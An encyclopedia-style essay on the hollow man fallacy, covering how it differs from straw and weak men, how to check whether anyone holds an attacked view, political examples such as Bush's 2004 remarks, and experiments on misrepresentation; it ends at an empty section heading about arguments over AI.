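# The hollow man fallacy: rebutting views that no actual opponent holds

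## What a hollow man is and where the term comes from

A hollow man is a position that a speaker makes up, attributes to vaguely identified opponents, and then refutes. Theorists of argument group it with the straw man, the better-known fallacy of distorting what an opponent said. The American philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey introduced the name in a 2011 article in the journal *Argumentation*, although other writers had already described the move.

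Suppose Nadia asks her baking club whether members should start weighing their flour instead of measuring it in cups. Tom answers, "Some people think that one gram too many ruins a loaf, and that anyone without a laboratory balance should give up baking. My grandmother never owned a scale and her bread was wonderful. Let's not waste an evening on this." Nobody in the club thinks that a gram ruins a loaf. Nadia didn't say so, and Tom didn't quite say that she did. His reply is a decent answer to that extreme view, but the club drops Nadia's question without discussing it.

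### The straw man and what is wrong with it

An ordinary straw man distorts a real statement. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, divides the fallacy into two steps: an arguer misrepresents someone's position or argument to make it easier to object to, then criticises the misrepresentation and acts as though the original had been refuted. The Dutch argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst give an example in which one person remarks that drinking does less harm to health than people often think, and the other replies that the first must think we can drink as much as we like. Tom would have done the same if he had told Nadia, "So you want us all to buy laboratory balances," because he would have been exaggerating her actual suggestion about weighing flour.

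The reasoning in such a reply can be flawless. Unlimited drinking does damage health, so people who care about their health should not drink without limit. Stevens points out that the reply need not be fallacious by itself, and that the problem appears only when someone compares the offender's version with what the other person said. Theorists therefore call the straw man a dialectical fallacy, a fault in how one arguer deals with another. Aikin and Casey (2017) write in *Straw man* that the only way to spot the misrepresentation is to know what a correct representation would be.

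Van Eemeren and Grootendorst built this idea into a system they called pragma-dialectics. It treats an argument as a joint procedure for resolving a difference of opinion, and a fallacy as any move that breaks the procedure's rules. Only one of the ten rules concerns logical validity. Another, the standpoint rule, allows a party to attack only a standpoint that the other party has actually put forward. *Fallacies (1)*, a textbook chapter by van Eemeren, Grootendorst and Snoeck Henkemans (2002), explains that when this rule is broken, the critic attacks one claim while the defender defends another. They then have two disagreements where they thought they had one, and any settlement they reach is spurious.

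It is less clear whether ordinary people accept the standpoint rule. In *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited*, van Eemeren and Garssen (2023) describe a long series of experiments, run between 1996 and 2008, in which people rated the reasonableness of short exchanges on a seven-point scale. Respondents generally gave fallacious moves low ratings and approved of their sound counterparts. But the fallacies tested broke four of the ten rules, and the standpoint rule was not one of them. The case for that rule is that a discussion needs it to settle anything.

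### From fictitious standpoints to hollow men

Textbooks allowed for the hollow man well before it had a name. In 1983, Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair defined the straw man as attributing position Q to someone whose position is really R, without saying whether Q had to be a distortion of R or could be unrelated to it. In 1992, van Eemeren and Grootendorst explicitly distinguished between misrepresenting an opponent's standpoint and attributing a fictitious one to the opponent.

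Their 2002 chapter with Francisca Snoeck Henkemans lists several ways of imputing a fictitious standpoint. A speaker can emphatically proclaim the opposite view, for example by saying that she personally believes in defending democracy, which implies that her opponent does not. She can also infer an opponent's opinion from the group he belongs to, saying that she finds this research useful but that he, as a business person, naturally sees it as a waste of money. Or she can invent the opponent along with the standpoint, using phrases such as "Nearly everyone thinks that …" or "Educators are of the opinion that …" without citing a survey or other evidence that such people exist. This last technique is the hollow man, although the term came nine years later.

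The name came from a separate line of work in the United States. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, added a form in which the critic reports the other side accurately but picks out its weakest argument or advocate and treats that as the best it has. Aikin and Casey later called this the weak man. Their example concerns locavorism, the movement for eating local and seasonal food. Its defender gives several independent reasons, among them that local food does not have to cross the country and that buying it sustains local farms. The critic replies that the fuel savings are very small, which may be right, but he then calls the whole movement ludicrous without answering the other reasons.

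In their 2011 article, Aikin and Casey grouped the hollow man with the straw man and the weak man. Their notes credit earlier work on the idea, both Johnson and Blair's definition and the Dutch work on fictitious standpoints. Aikin and Casey added the name and a narrower category. The term "fictitious standpoint" covers views attributed to a particular individual who could answer for herself, like the business person, as well as views attributed to the anonymous "educators", whereas a hollow man is attributed to nobody in particular. They also held that each of the three forms has harmless uses, which departs from pragma-dialectics, where every breach of a rule is a fallacy.

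Aikin and Casey eventually concluded that accurate quotation and pure invention belong in one family because all three forms misreport the state of a debate. *Straw Man Arguments* (2022), the book that collects their work on the subject, describes straw manning as an argument about arguments, with no logical form of its own. The speaker tells an audience what the other side has to offer and draws a conclusion about the other side's worth. The audience matters a good deal on this account, since Nadia knows what she asked but the bakers at the far end of the kitchen may have only Tom's version to go on.

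### The parts of the definition

*Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) gives the fullest definition of a hollow man. A speaker invents a plainly silly position outright, attributes it to a supposedly real but vaguely defined opponent, and refutes it, thereby suggesting that the opposition does not merit rational discussion.

Tom made up the gram fanatic's view rather than distorting Nadia's. In practice, an invented view can be hard to tell from a distorted one, because a view can be distorted until it no longer resembles the original.

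The opponent in a hollow man argument is only vaguely identified. The group the speaker points to usually exists, but none of its members holds the view. Popular accounts tend to blur this. Farnam Street's *Bad Arguments and How to Avoid Them* defines the hollow man as a weak case attributed to a non-existent group, but its example combines a real group, animal rights activists, with an invented demand that dogs have exactly the legal standing of humans, so that a dog would have to wear clothes or face arrest for indecency.

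The speaker designs a hollow man to be easy to refute, so the rebuttal is often correct. Tom's grandmother did bake good bread without a scale, and disputing that shifts the argument to her baking.

A hollow man suggests that the opposition deserves no hearing, as Tom does when he replies, "Let's not waste an evening on this." Aikin and Casey argue that this suggestion is what makes the hollow man a fallacy, because it closes a discussion too early and casts doubt on the other side's competence. A logic textbook writer who makes up a foolish argument for an exercise does neither.

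### Why "some say" protects the speaker

Aikin and Casey identify the phrase "some say" as the telltale sign of a hollow man. Speakers use it to avoid naming who supposedly holds the view, which protects them from being accused of lying.

If Tom had said that Nadia thinks a gram ruins a loaf, she could have denied it, and anyone who had been listening could have backed her up. But "some people think" commits him only to the claim that a few such people exist somewhere. To prove him wrong, someone would have to ask every baker alive. Anyone who protests also risks looking like one of the people he meant, and if Nadia objects, he can truthfully say that he never mentioned her. Van Eemeren and his co-authors observe that misattribution works best on an audience that does not know the opponent's original standpoint. A hollow man has no original standpoint, so even a well-informed audience has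 nothing to check the report against.

A vague attribution alone does not show that the opponent is invented, though. American presidents traditionally do not name their opponents in the State of the Union address, but those opponents may be real.

### Two cases from American politics

Aikin and Casey's example is a *Wall Street Journal* column by the conservative writer Peggy Noonan, published in March 2012 while the radio host Rush Limbaugh was facing criticism for his remarks. Noonan asked why the left should be worse. "Some left-wing men", she wrote, think their support for abortion rights entitles them to talk crudely about women, and she presented their reasoning as a speech by an imaginary man. He boasts that he would let women "kill kids at any point until they're 15" and concludes that he may call women in public life obscene names.

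No one holds the view in that speech, and Noonan named no one. Her defenders could say that readers would take the speech as comic exaggeration, and that her underlying suspicion, that some men use their politics to excuse their own sexism, is plausible. It may well be true of somebody, but she gave no evidence for it, and the speech encourages readers to despise these men without asking who they are or how they would defend themselves.

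The other case comes from The NonSequitur, the blog on which Casey and Aikin collect specimens of bad argument. Most of its targets are conservatives, so its post on the liberal comedian Bill Maher is a useful counterweight. Robert De Niro had made a joke about white people at a fundraiser for Barack Obama, and the Republican politician Newt Gingrich had demanded an apology from the president. Maher asked when Americans had started to believe they have "the right to never hear anything we don't like". He attributed the same belief to people in other recent rows, including those angry at Limbaugh, and proposed a National Day of No Outrage. He remarked that a shopper who dislikes a free sample of ham pudding spits it into a napkin and does not declare a holy war on ham.

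The blog concedes that some public outrage is fake, including Gingrich's, but objects that nobody had claimed the right Maher was mocking. Limbaugh's critics objected that an influential broadcaster had made misogynistic attacks on a particular woman, and telling them to change the channel does not answer that objection. Maher attributes the view to a vague "we", which is cleverer than "some people" because it sounds like self-criticism. His argument is a less clear example of a hollow man than Noonan's, because the people he had in mind really were demanding apologies. His version could fairly be called a gross exaggeration of their demand, which would make it a straw man.

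### Competing uses of the term

Writers disagree about how strictly to define a hollow man. In *Why We Argue*, a book that Farnam Street quotes, Aikin and Robert Talisse define it as responding to arguments that "nobody on the opposing side has ever made". Under looser definitions, it is enough that the speaker has never come across anyone who holds the view. In the Dutch textbook, the fault is that the speaker gives no evidence that anyone holds it. A speaker can commit the fallacy under both the looser definitions and the textbook's even if someone does happen to hold the view.

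Even Casey and Aikin's blog, The NonSequitur, uses the term loosely. *I don't agree with this, but* applies it to the *New York Times* columnist Bret Stephens, who voiced hostility to immigrants in a column and later explained that he had been channelling what "ordinary people" might think. These people are vague, as a hollow man's opponents are, but Stephens did not want to refute them. On the blog's reading, he invoked them to get their view a respectful hearing, which is nearly the opposite of what Tom did to Nadia.

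Mary Leng's review of the 2022 book in the *Times Literary Supplement*, which Arnon Grunberg's *Norms* quotes at length, uses "hollow man" for a different move. She describes it as the "nuclear option" of dismissing whatever an opponent says for a proposition as a smokescreen for their real and terrible reasons. The speaker calls the opponent a bigot and advises the audience not to listen. Here the opponent can be a named person who does hold the proposition, and the speaker invents at most the motive. The Dutch textbook classes this as a form of personal attack that treats someone's arguments as rationalisations.

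Her reading does have some basis in the authors' own work. The NonSequitur's 2014 post *Nowhere man* discusses the broadcaster Laura Ingraham's claim that people on the left believe "in their heart of hearts" that some Americans must die of Ebola to repay a debt to Africa. The post suggests that the purpose of such an invention may be to make opponents look dishonest as well as monstrous, since they never state the view in public. An accusation of hidden motives can therefore contain a hollow man, as Ingraham's did. But such an accusation can also be true, because people sometimes conceal their reasons, and checking this requires evidence about their sincerity.

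From here on, "hollow man" is used strictly, to mean an invented position that someone attributes to real but vaguely identified opponents and refutes as if it were theirs. A holder is any person or body that has asserted the view, or has asserted something that commits them to it. If one of the people Tom was vaguely referring to turns out to be a holder, he did not attack a hollow man. He was still careless, since he didn't know this person existed, and he may have attacked a weak man instead.

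## How to tell whether anyone holds the view

Someone who suspects a hollow man has to find out whether the view under attack has any holders. Exposing a straw man or a weak man takes different evidence. Locavorism makes a good comparison because it is a real position with real defenders. Serenity, its defender in *Don’t Feed The Trolls*, has a third reason besides shorter transport and support for local farms, which is that local food doesn't depend on petroleum-intensive fertiliser. A critic could attack her in any of these ways:

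| Form | The critic's reply | Who holds the view attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Straw man | "Serenity wants to ban all imported food." | Nobody in the conversation, but it exaggerates what Serenity said |
| Weak man | "Shipping food uses very little fuel, so locavorism is ludicrous." | Serenity did mention transport, as one reason among three |
| Hollow man | "Some people think anyone caught eating a banana in Norway should go to prison." | Nobody, and nothing Serenity said leads to it |

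Serenity can answer the straw man by repeating what she said, and the weak man by pointing to the fertiliser and the farms. She has nothing to quote against the hollow man, so someone has to check whether anyone wants to jail people for eating bananas.

### When a distortion becomes an invention

A straw man distorts something an opponent did say. As president, George W. Bush told Republican supporters that "some say perhaps we ought to just pull out of Iraq", and called the idea foolhardy. CBS News' *The President And The Straw Man* points out that even the fastest plan, which only a few Democrats backed, would have taken six months. Although Bush attributed the view only to "some", he was exaggerating a real proposal, so this is a straw man rather than a hollow man.

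A practical way to tell a distorted view from an invented one is to ask whether the critic started from a statement someone actually made. If so, the result is a distortion, however wild.

Small changes of wording can be harder to judge. In *Metalinguistic disagreements, underdetermination and the straw man fallacy*, Lewiński (2020) discusses a speaker, Barbara, who wants more support for young parents because having a child brings a lot of financial charges. "Having a child can be a financial weight" is a fair restatement. "Having a child means financial ruin" exaggerates, and "it only is about the money" adds a restriction she never expressed. Lewiński argues that we can see these differences without knowing what Barbara privately thinks.

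But he doubts that every speaker has one "real argument" for others to get right or wrong. In another of his examples, a candidate for head of a university department says he has written "a number of books", and a committee member counts only one. The candidate is counting co-authored books, a forthcoming one and a manuscript. The word "book" has no settled meaning that decides between them, so neither is necessarily misrepresenting the other. When a charge depends on a word like this, the two sides should first agree on what the word means.

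### How many people hold it, and which ones

Suppose that one obscure blogger does want to jail banana eaters. Attacking that view is then no longer a hollow man, and it is a weak man only if the critic treats the blogger as locavorism's best representative. Saying that "some people" hold the view would be literally true but still misleading. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directed a public policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CBS News that "some" suggests far more people than there are.

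In a 2015 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan considered how the number of people who hold a foolish position affects whether criticising it is fair. People had accused him of straw manning when he criticised such positions. He argued that criticism of a named person is fair only if that person holds the position. Criticism of a whole viewpoint is always unfair if no one holds the foolish position attributed to it. If some people do, the criticism is unfair only when the critic overstates how common the position is.

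In Caplan's remaining two cases, a critic blames a movement's leading adherents, or its best ones, for the mistakes of the rank and file. This is unfair if the people blamed reject those mistakes. Caplan thinks leaders are seldom blamed unfairly, because people rarely rise to lead a movement by correcting their own side. He thinks the best adherents often are, because finding them takes effort.

Caplan concludes that anyone making the hollow man charge has to compare how common a view is alleged to be with how common it is when measured. He writes that he had never heard that the minimum wage might have a downside until he began studying economics at 17. He applies the same rule to his own side, since he has often heard libertarians say that the drug war has failed because there are still drugs. He is right that a view can sound silly and still be popular, but the post contains no survey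 figures, and his teenage memories don't measure how common a view is.

A critic replying to voters can fairly attack a view that many of them hold, even if no economist defends it, but can't then claim to have answered the economists. One of Caplan's readers objected that attacking a common argument doesn't debunk a philosophy, because most adherents of any philosophy believe some stupid things. This is a fair limit on Caplan's rule. A critic can accurately report that most supporters of a policy give a bad reason for it and still commit the weak man fallacy by concluding that there is no good one.

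### Views that opponents deny holding

Another reader complained that critics call Somalia a "libertarian paradise". A third explained the critics' reasoning, which is that if government becomes weak enough, organisations that serve only themselves will take its place, so Somalia is what libertarian policies would produce. Critics may argue this, but it is a prediction that libertarians can reject without contradicting themselves, so it doesn't justify reporting that they want their country to resemble Somalia.

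In *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments*, Walton and Macagno (2019) explain when a critic can hold people to something they never said. The critic needs evidence that a person is committed to one claim, and a general rule that whoever accepts that claim is also committed to a second. Opponents can challenge the evidence or argue that the case is an exception to the rule. Speakers can't deny what their words entail without contradicting themselves, but they can disown what their words only suggest. If Serenity said that all imported food was harmful, she would be committed to the view that imported bananas were harmful. If she said only that she preferred local apples, she could deny having any view about bananas.

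### When there are more than two sides

An attack can also fit one opponent and misrepresent another. Lewiński (2013), in *Polylogical fallacies*, illustrates this with an invented exchange between three candidates in Egypt's 2012 presidential election. Shafiq wants the supporters of the fallen president, Hosni Mubarak, to stay in power. Morsi wants to remove them and install an Islamic order. Sabahy also wants to remove them, but without creating an Islamic state. When Sabahy says that a revolution need not lead to an Islamic republic, Shafiq accuses him of contradicting himself, claiming that he was "just saying" that Egyptians crave an Islamic order. Sabahy replies that Morsi said that.

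Shafiq has reported a real view accurately but attributed it to the wrong opponent, which Lewiński calls a collateral straw man. Anyone who heard only Shafiq and Sabahy might wrongly conclude that Shafiq had invented the view. Vague labels such as "critics of the war" make this confusion easy, because one critic may hold a view that the others reject.

### A test for the charge

Walton and Macagno set out nine steps for deciding whether someone has attacked a straw man. The first two are to identify the proposition under attack and to work out whether it was the original arguer's conclusion, a premise or the link between them. The third is to look for a quotation or other text showing what the arguer said. If none turns up, the attacker must find one (step four), and the attack fails if he can't (step five). If there is a text, the sixth and seventh steps are to compare it with the attacked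 proposition and try to derive the proposition from it. Under the last two steps, the attack is a straw man if the proposition is too far from the text, and commits no fallacy if it is close enough. Anyone with a better reading of the text can reopen the question.

This procedure assumes an identifiable arguer with words to quote. To test a charge about "some people", it needs extra steps for finding out who they are and how typical they are:

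1. **Fix the exact claim.** Write it down in the speaker's words, keeping terms such as "all" and "cannot". If the speaker ran two claims together, separate them.
2. **Identify the group.** Work out from the context whom the speaker was answering.
3. **Search for holders.** Look at what members of that group said before the attack.
4. **Compare wording and strength.** Put the claim next to the closest quotation.
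5. **Ask how representative the holders are.** Compare their number and standing with what the speaker implied.
6. **Classify the attack.** It is a hollow man if nobody in the group holds the view and it doesn't distort anything they said. It is a straw man if it exaggerates a milder view, and a weak man if it presents a real but weak view as the group's best. If the speaker reported the group fairly, the charge is false.

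The historian A. J. P. Taylor gave a model for comparing wording in 1961, after Hugh Trevor-Roper harshly criticised his book on the origins of the Second World War. Taylor published an eleven-row table with Trevor-Roper's descriptions on the left and Taylor's own sentences on the right. According to one description, Taylor thought Western statesmen should have conceded all of Hitler's demands. The passage beside it says only that British statesmen tried to balance firmness with conciliation and struck the wrong balance. Trevor-Roper replied that he had been summarising many passages, so no single quotation could match his descriptions. Walton and Macagno accept that point but still recommend the table for setting out the evidence.

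People can disagree about what even a short quotation means. In 1999 Al Gore said in a television interview, "I took the initiative in creating the Internet", and opponents mocked him for claiming to have invented it. Walton and Macagno compare this with saying that Franklin Roosevelt took the initiative in creating the atomic bomb, which doesn't imply that he built it. But saying that Theodore Roosevelt took the initiative in opening the arbitration court at The Hague does suggest that he opened it. They conclude that the context doesn't support the mockers' reading, because Gore was describing his work in Congress. At worst, though, his opponents attacked a straw man rather than a hollow man, since they started from something he said.

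### Who has to produce the evidence

"Nobody says that" is a claim about every member of a group, so one quotation can refute it, but no practical search can completely prove it. The speaker who said "some people think" has a much easier task, since one name is enough to show that someone holds the view, and the speaker presumably had someone in mind. Walton and Macagno place the burden on this speaker. Under their "burden of quotation", anyone who reports another person's view should be able to show that the words and their context support the report.

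If the speaker can't name anyone who holds the view, the attribution is unsupported, but someone may still hold it. An accuser who says that nobody does is making a separate claim, and should search before making it. Asking the speaker who holds the view is safer.

### Bush and the people who doubted self-government

In 2004, journalists asked Bush's spokesman who held a view that Bush had rejected. On 30 April, at a news conference with the Canadian prime minister, a reporter had asked Bush what he would like Canada to do in Iraq. *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Paul Martin of Canada* (2004), the official transcript in the Public Papers of the Presidents, shows that he ended his answer by saying that "a lot of people in the world" don't believe that those "whose skin color may not be the same as ours" can be free and govern themselves. He strongly rejected that belief.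 Some readers may want to reply that nobody says that.

Bush's remarks mixed a doubt about whether democracy could work in the Middle East with a claim about skin colour. Some people did hold that doubt, and Bush had already mentioned it that January. VOA's *MIDDLE EAST AND N-E-D* (2004) quotes him calling it condescending to assume that whole cultures were incompatible with self-government.

One person who held the view was the conservative columnist George Will. His response to the April remark, HeraldNet's *Bush’s view of Iraq lacks traditional conservatism* (2004), begins "Oh? Who?" Will accused Bush of vaguely smearing his doubters as racists, then defended their doubt. He questioned whether America could use political power to produce the culture that democracy needed in Iraq, though he accepted that democratic institutions sometimes help to create such a culture. He cited John Stuart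 Mill's view that limited, democratic government suits only people "in the maturity of their faculties", and challenged those who thought it a mistake "to doubt Iraqi faculties today" to say why. Doubting that Iraqis were ready is a weaker claim than saying that they could never govern themselves, so "can't self-govern" would be a straw man of Will's position.

By contrast, the president's press secretary, Scott McClellan, named no one who held the skin-colour claim. A reporter asked him that same afternoon whom the president had been talking about, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Scott McClellan* (2004). McClellan answered that some people think those in certain Middle Eastern countries cannot be free. He again named no one when asked whether anyone was saying that "dark-skinned Muslims cannot govern themselves".

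Bush had also made the claim at a news conference on 13 April, when he said that "some of the debate" over Iraq centred on people not believing that Muslims, or perhaps brown-skinned people, could govern themselves. The Progressive (2004) objected that this belief was not the reason for the reporters' questions. They had asked, for instance, whether the international coalition in Iraq was just window dressing.

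"Nobody says that" is almost certainly false as a statement about the whole world. Defenders of colonial rule and apartheid had made the skin-colour claim within living memory, and some racists surely still believed it in 2004. But Bush was answering doubts about his Iraq policy, and on 13 April he had explicitly presented the belief as part of that debate. Neither he nor McClellan named a critic of the policy who held it, and Will's doubts were about culture. Attributing the skin-colour claim to those critics therefore looks like a hollow man, although a quotation from one of them could change that conclusion.

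### How an improved view produces a false charge

McClellan had replaced a claim about skin colour with a claim about countries that some people did hold. Anyone who mistook his version for the president's words might think Will was complaining about a smear Bush never made. Will conceded that Bush might have meant McClellan's version, but judged Bush by what he had suggested.

Aikin and Casey call an improved version like this an iron man. Their main example comes from a 2012 television interview in which Lesley Stahl reminded Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in the House of Representatives, that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes during a recession. Cantor denied that Reagan had ever raised taxes, and his spokesperson interrupted to say, wrongly, that Stahl was mistaken.

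The blogger Jim Hoft then defended Cantor by pointing out that the top rate of income tax had fallen from 70 to 28 percent under Reagan. He also accused Democrats of pretending that Reagan's tax increases had equalled his cuts. The claim that taxes fell overall is much easier to defend than the claim that they never rose. But Cantor had claimed that they never rose, and Stahl had answered that claim. Readers who knew only Hoft's version would think that she had attacked a view nobody held.

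Aikin and Casey recommend improving an opponent's argument in many cases, such as when a teacher restates a student's muddled objection in a stronger form. They object when the improvement makes earlier critics look as though they attacked a straw man. A search for people who held the view therefore has to cover what people had said by the time of the criticism. Stahl's question was fair if it matched what Cantor said to her, even if his supporters later improved on it. A critic who wants to refute the party's tax policy, and not only Cantor's account of history, still has to answer the improved version.

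## When the move is a fallacy and whether it persuades

A speaker may do nothing wrong by attacking a view, even if a thorough search finds nobody who holds it. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey argue that exaggerating a view, picking out a weak one and making one up can all help a discussion, and that the fault lies in how the speaker uses the result.

### Harmless inventions

Logic textbooks contain many invented arguments that hardly anyone would make, so that students can study the form of a bad argument without blaming a particular person for it. Teachers do something similar in class. Aikin and Casey imagine a music teacher who tells a student that her playing sounds like a tortured cat. The exaggeration makes the student notice her intonation, and the lesson goes on. A baking teacher might ask, "Suppose someone told you that more yeast always makes better bread. What would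 go wrong?" The word "suppose" shows that the teacher isn't reporting anyone's opinion.

Speakers also invent views when they answer an objection before anyone raises it. If Nadia had put her proposal to the baking club in writing, she might have added, "Some of you might say that scales are expensive, but we could share one." No member has complained about the price, but a sensible member could, so answering the objection early saves time. Aikin and Casey list "some might say" among the telltale phrases of a hollow man, but a speaker who uses it is still being helpful if she has picked an objection worth answering. If Nadia had written, "Some of you might say that scales are witchcraft," she would have been mocking anyone who disagreed with her.

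Friends sometimes distort each other's arguments on purpose. Stevens mentions arguers who play devil's advocate by misreading an argument to show its author how an uncharitable audience might later misread it.

The State of the Union address is different because custom explains why the president names no opponents. Listeners in Congress can often tell whom the president means, and the other party broadcasts a reply the same evening. The custom excuses the vagueness, but a president who makes up a view and attributes it to "some in this chamber" is still attacking a hollow man.

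### When an invention becomes a fallacy

Aikin and Casey give two conditions for a fallacy, which also apply to straw men and weak men: the move closes off argument prematurely, and it illegitimately impugns the other side's competence. Tom meets both. If he had added, "But there may be better reasons for using scales, so let's hear them," he would still have invented the gram fanatic, but he would have left the discussion open.

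The word "competence" is a little narrow. Bush's remark about skin colour made his critics look like racists rather than poor reasoners, which is why George Will objected to it. Elsewhere in the paper, Aikin and Casey write more broadly of painting people as not worth taking seriously, which covers bad character as well as bad logic.

The words "prematurely" and "illegitimately" are harder to apply. Aikin and Casey accept that some views deserve only a brief dismissal. One of their examples is the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets soldiers' funerals with signs blaming the deaths on America's tolerance of homosexuality. They imagine a woman whose synagogue the church has picketed. She says people should just ignore the church, and they don't accuse her of a fallacy. Whether a speaker has closed a discussion too early therefore depends on what the other side could have contributed. Someone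 who sees no point in kitchen scales will think Tom ended the discussion at the right moment.

This could make the charge of fallacy depend on which side one is on. But a hollow man is a bad reason for ending a discussion even when it should end. If scales aren't worth an evening, the reason can't be that an imaginary fanatic is wrong about them.

A sincere speaker is a harder case. Suppose Tom gives the same speech because he believes his cousin, who invented the claim that the club's newer members are all obsessed with grams. Aikin and Casey describe the speaker as making up a silly argument "in order to suggest" that the opposition lacks critical skill, which sounds deliberate. Stevens, however, says that a straw man can come from negligence or even an innocent misunderstanding, and counts it as a moral wrong only when the speaker acts intentionally or is culpably negligent.

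The same distinction applies to Tom. His argument is fallacious whatever he believes, because the club drops Nadia's question for a bad reason. How much to blame him depends on how easily he could have found out the truth, and he could have asked Nadia, who was in the room. A speaker who had relied on a newspaper's false report of a survey would have a better excuse.

If the sincere Tom had invited other reasons for using scales, he would still have broken the standpoint rule of pragma-dialectics by attacking a standpoint that nobody had put forward. But under Aikin and Casey's conditions, he would only have made a false report, which someone could correct before the discussion continued. Their view fits the harmless cases better, since the standpoint rule is about attacks on an actual opponent and hardly applies to a teacher's exercise.

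### What a rebuttal implies about everyone else

Tom never says that the gram fanatic is the best advocate for scales. His listeners infer it, and Aikin and Casey explain this inference using an idea from the British philosopher Paul Grice. Grice observed that we often work out what people mean by assuming that they are trying to be cooperative, for instance by saying things that are relevant and that they believe. If a host asks how dinner was and a guest replies that the plates were lovely, the host will infer that the guest didn't like the food.

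Listeners make the same assumption about a speaker's choice of which argument to answer. According to Aikin and Casey's 2011 article, quoted in *Reformulating the climate change debate* (Wackers, 2015), a speaker who passes over the other arguments implies that they "are not worth responding to". Tom's listeners can reason that he wants to help the club decide, so he would answer the strongest case for scales. Since he answered only the gram fanatic, they can conclude that the fanatic's case is the strongest. They will also assume that the fanatic exists, since there would be little point in rebutting a view that nobody held.

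A speaker can block the inference by saying how the argument compares with others. In an example from Aikin and Casey, Angelina tells Brad that she has heard many arguments against gay marriage, then describes a "particularly bad one" from a blogger, who argued that if gay people could marry, nothing would prevent him from marrying his box turtle. Brad therefore has no reason to think this is the best argument available, and they can laugh at it and go on to the others.

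Wackers points out that leaving any argument unanswered, strong or weak, could suggest that it wasn't worth answering. Nobody has time to answer everything, so this suggestion alone can't make a rebuttal fallacious. Whether it is fallacious depends on how far the suggestion misleads. If Tom had answered the three best reasons for using scales, his silence about a fourth would have done little harm.

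### Who falls for it

Aikin and Casey write that straw manning works only on people who are unaware of the misrepresentation. To recognize a hollow man, listeners need to know what a whole side thinks, not just what one person said. A member who had spent years among bakers who use scales might ask Tom whom he had in mind, while a newcomer would probably take his word for it.

A hollow man may work on some audiences without fooling them. In another passage that Wackers quotes, Aikin and Casey describe many straw men as "theater for those with whom the speaker already agrees". Readers of Peggy Noonan's column could have enjoyed her imaginary left-wing man without believing that anyone talks like him, and come away with an even lower opinion of the left. Pointing out that he doesn't exist would do little to change their minds.

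Stevens argues that a straw man can fool even the person whose view it distorts, though theorists have usually assumed that it can't, because people know what they meant. She imagines Susan, who leaves her job in the early 1970s because of what we would now call sexual harassment. Susan has no such term and can only give her father, who relies on her income, a jumbled account of what happened. He answers that there are annoying people at every job. Susan can't explain what is wrong with his version, so she accepts it and begs for her job back the next day.

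People can also forget their own reasons. In another of Stevens's examples, Finn gives his partner James a careful argument for sending their child to a private school. A year later, James accuses him of having rationalised his snobbery. Finn no longer remembers the details of his argument and comes to believe the accusation. Stevens considers such cases worse than an ordinary straw man because Susan and Finn lose track of their own arguments, whereas the target of an ordinary straw man still remembers the original.

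A hollow man can't do this, because it isn't a version of anyone's reasons. Nadia will not come to believe that she said a gram ruins a loaf. But she might wrongly come to believe that other people who weigh their flour think so, and drop her suggestion to avoid being taken for one of them.

### Experiments on misrepresentation

Psychologists and linguists have tested whether straw men persuade people, but they have mostly studied those that distort an opponent's view. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) reviews this research and lists the hollow man as one of the three forms of straw man, but names no experiment on it.

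George Bizer, Sirel Kozak and Leigh Ann Holterman published one of the earliest studies in 2009. They illustrated the straw man with Bush's remark about skin colour, which Wackers classes as a hollow man. In their experiments, people read statements from two fictitious candidates for public office and then chose between them. One statement either did or did not contain a straw man. The researchers told some participants that the election was in their own state and others that it was in a distant one.

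Across the whole sample, the straw man made no difference. It helped the candidate who used it when the election was held far away, but not when it was held nearby. Younis reports that it also worked better on people with a high need for structure, who like to form an opinion quickly. Both results suggest that a straw man works best on people who aren't reading carefully.

In three experiments in French, *What makes a straw man acceptable?* (Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, 2019) found that participants considered a straw man more acceptable when it attacked a speaker's argument rather than their main claim, and when it echoed something the speaker had said explicitly rather than implied. They found it less acceptable when the attacker introduced the distorted argument with *puisque* ("since"), which can signal that a reason comes from someone else. *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw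 Man Fallacies?* (Schumann, 2022) adds that people easily notice when someone using a straw man disagrees with the target. Participants in the earlier experiments also agreed less with speakers who used straw men than with those who argued fairly.

Younis ran three preregistered experiments, each with 200 people. Participants read six exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B then restated them accurately, misrepresented them or did not restate them, and gave an argument for the other charity. B's own argument was the same every time. The table shows how misrepresenting A changed the ratings, in points on a seven-point scale.

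| What participants rated | Compared with accurate restatement | Compared with no restatement |
|---|---|---|
| B's trustworthiness | 0.39 lower | 0.35 lower |
| Reasonableness of B's reply | 0.74 lower | 0.67 lower |
| Persuasiveness of B's message | 0.15 lower (not significant) | 0.03 higher (not significant) |
| Preference for B's charity | No difference | 0.11 higher (not significant) |

The reasonableness result helps fill a gap in the Dutch experiments, which had never tested the standpoint rule. Younis used the same scale and found that ordinary people objected to a breach of that rule but were no less willing to choose B's charity. Younis suggests that they judged B's conduct separately from B's argument, which would be sensible. Accurately restating A's arguments gave B no significant advantage over saying nothing about them.

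Few people have strong loyalties when choosing between two charities, so politics might produce different results. Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, used political exchanges in which half of the straw men supported the participant's own ideology and half opposed it. They tested how well participants remembered the original argument, asked them to rate the arguments and then interviewed them. They concluded that evaluating a political argument is distinct from being able to spot a fallacy in it. If so, teaching people to recognise hollow men might not stop them from liking the ones aimed at the other side.

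In all of these studies, participants could read what the other speaker had said. To check that readers could tell misrepresentations from fair restatements, Younis first had a separate group of 81 people rate both for accuracy. The misrepresentations averaged 2.54 out of 7 and the fair restatements 4.88. B may have lost trust because readers compared B's version with A's words. Participants in the main experiments weren't asked whether they had noticed the distortion, so it is unclear whether those who missed it trusted B any less.

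A hollow man gives readers no original statement to compare it with, so a speaker who uses one might not lose any trust. The phrase "some people think" might still make readers suspicious, as *puisque* seems to have done, because both signal that the speaker is reporting someone else's view. But *puisque* referred to words that the participants had just read, which may have prompted them to check.

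Younis's trust ratings also concern the speaker who did the misrepresenting, whereas Aikin and Casey worry mainly about the effect on the other side. An experimenter could test their account of the hollow man by showing people the same rebuttal aimed either at "some people" or at a named opponent. Participants would then estimate how many people hold the view and say whether they want to hear more from that side.

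## Charges of attacking nobody in arguments about AI

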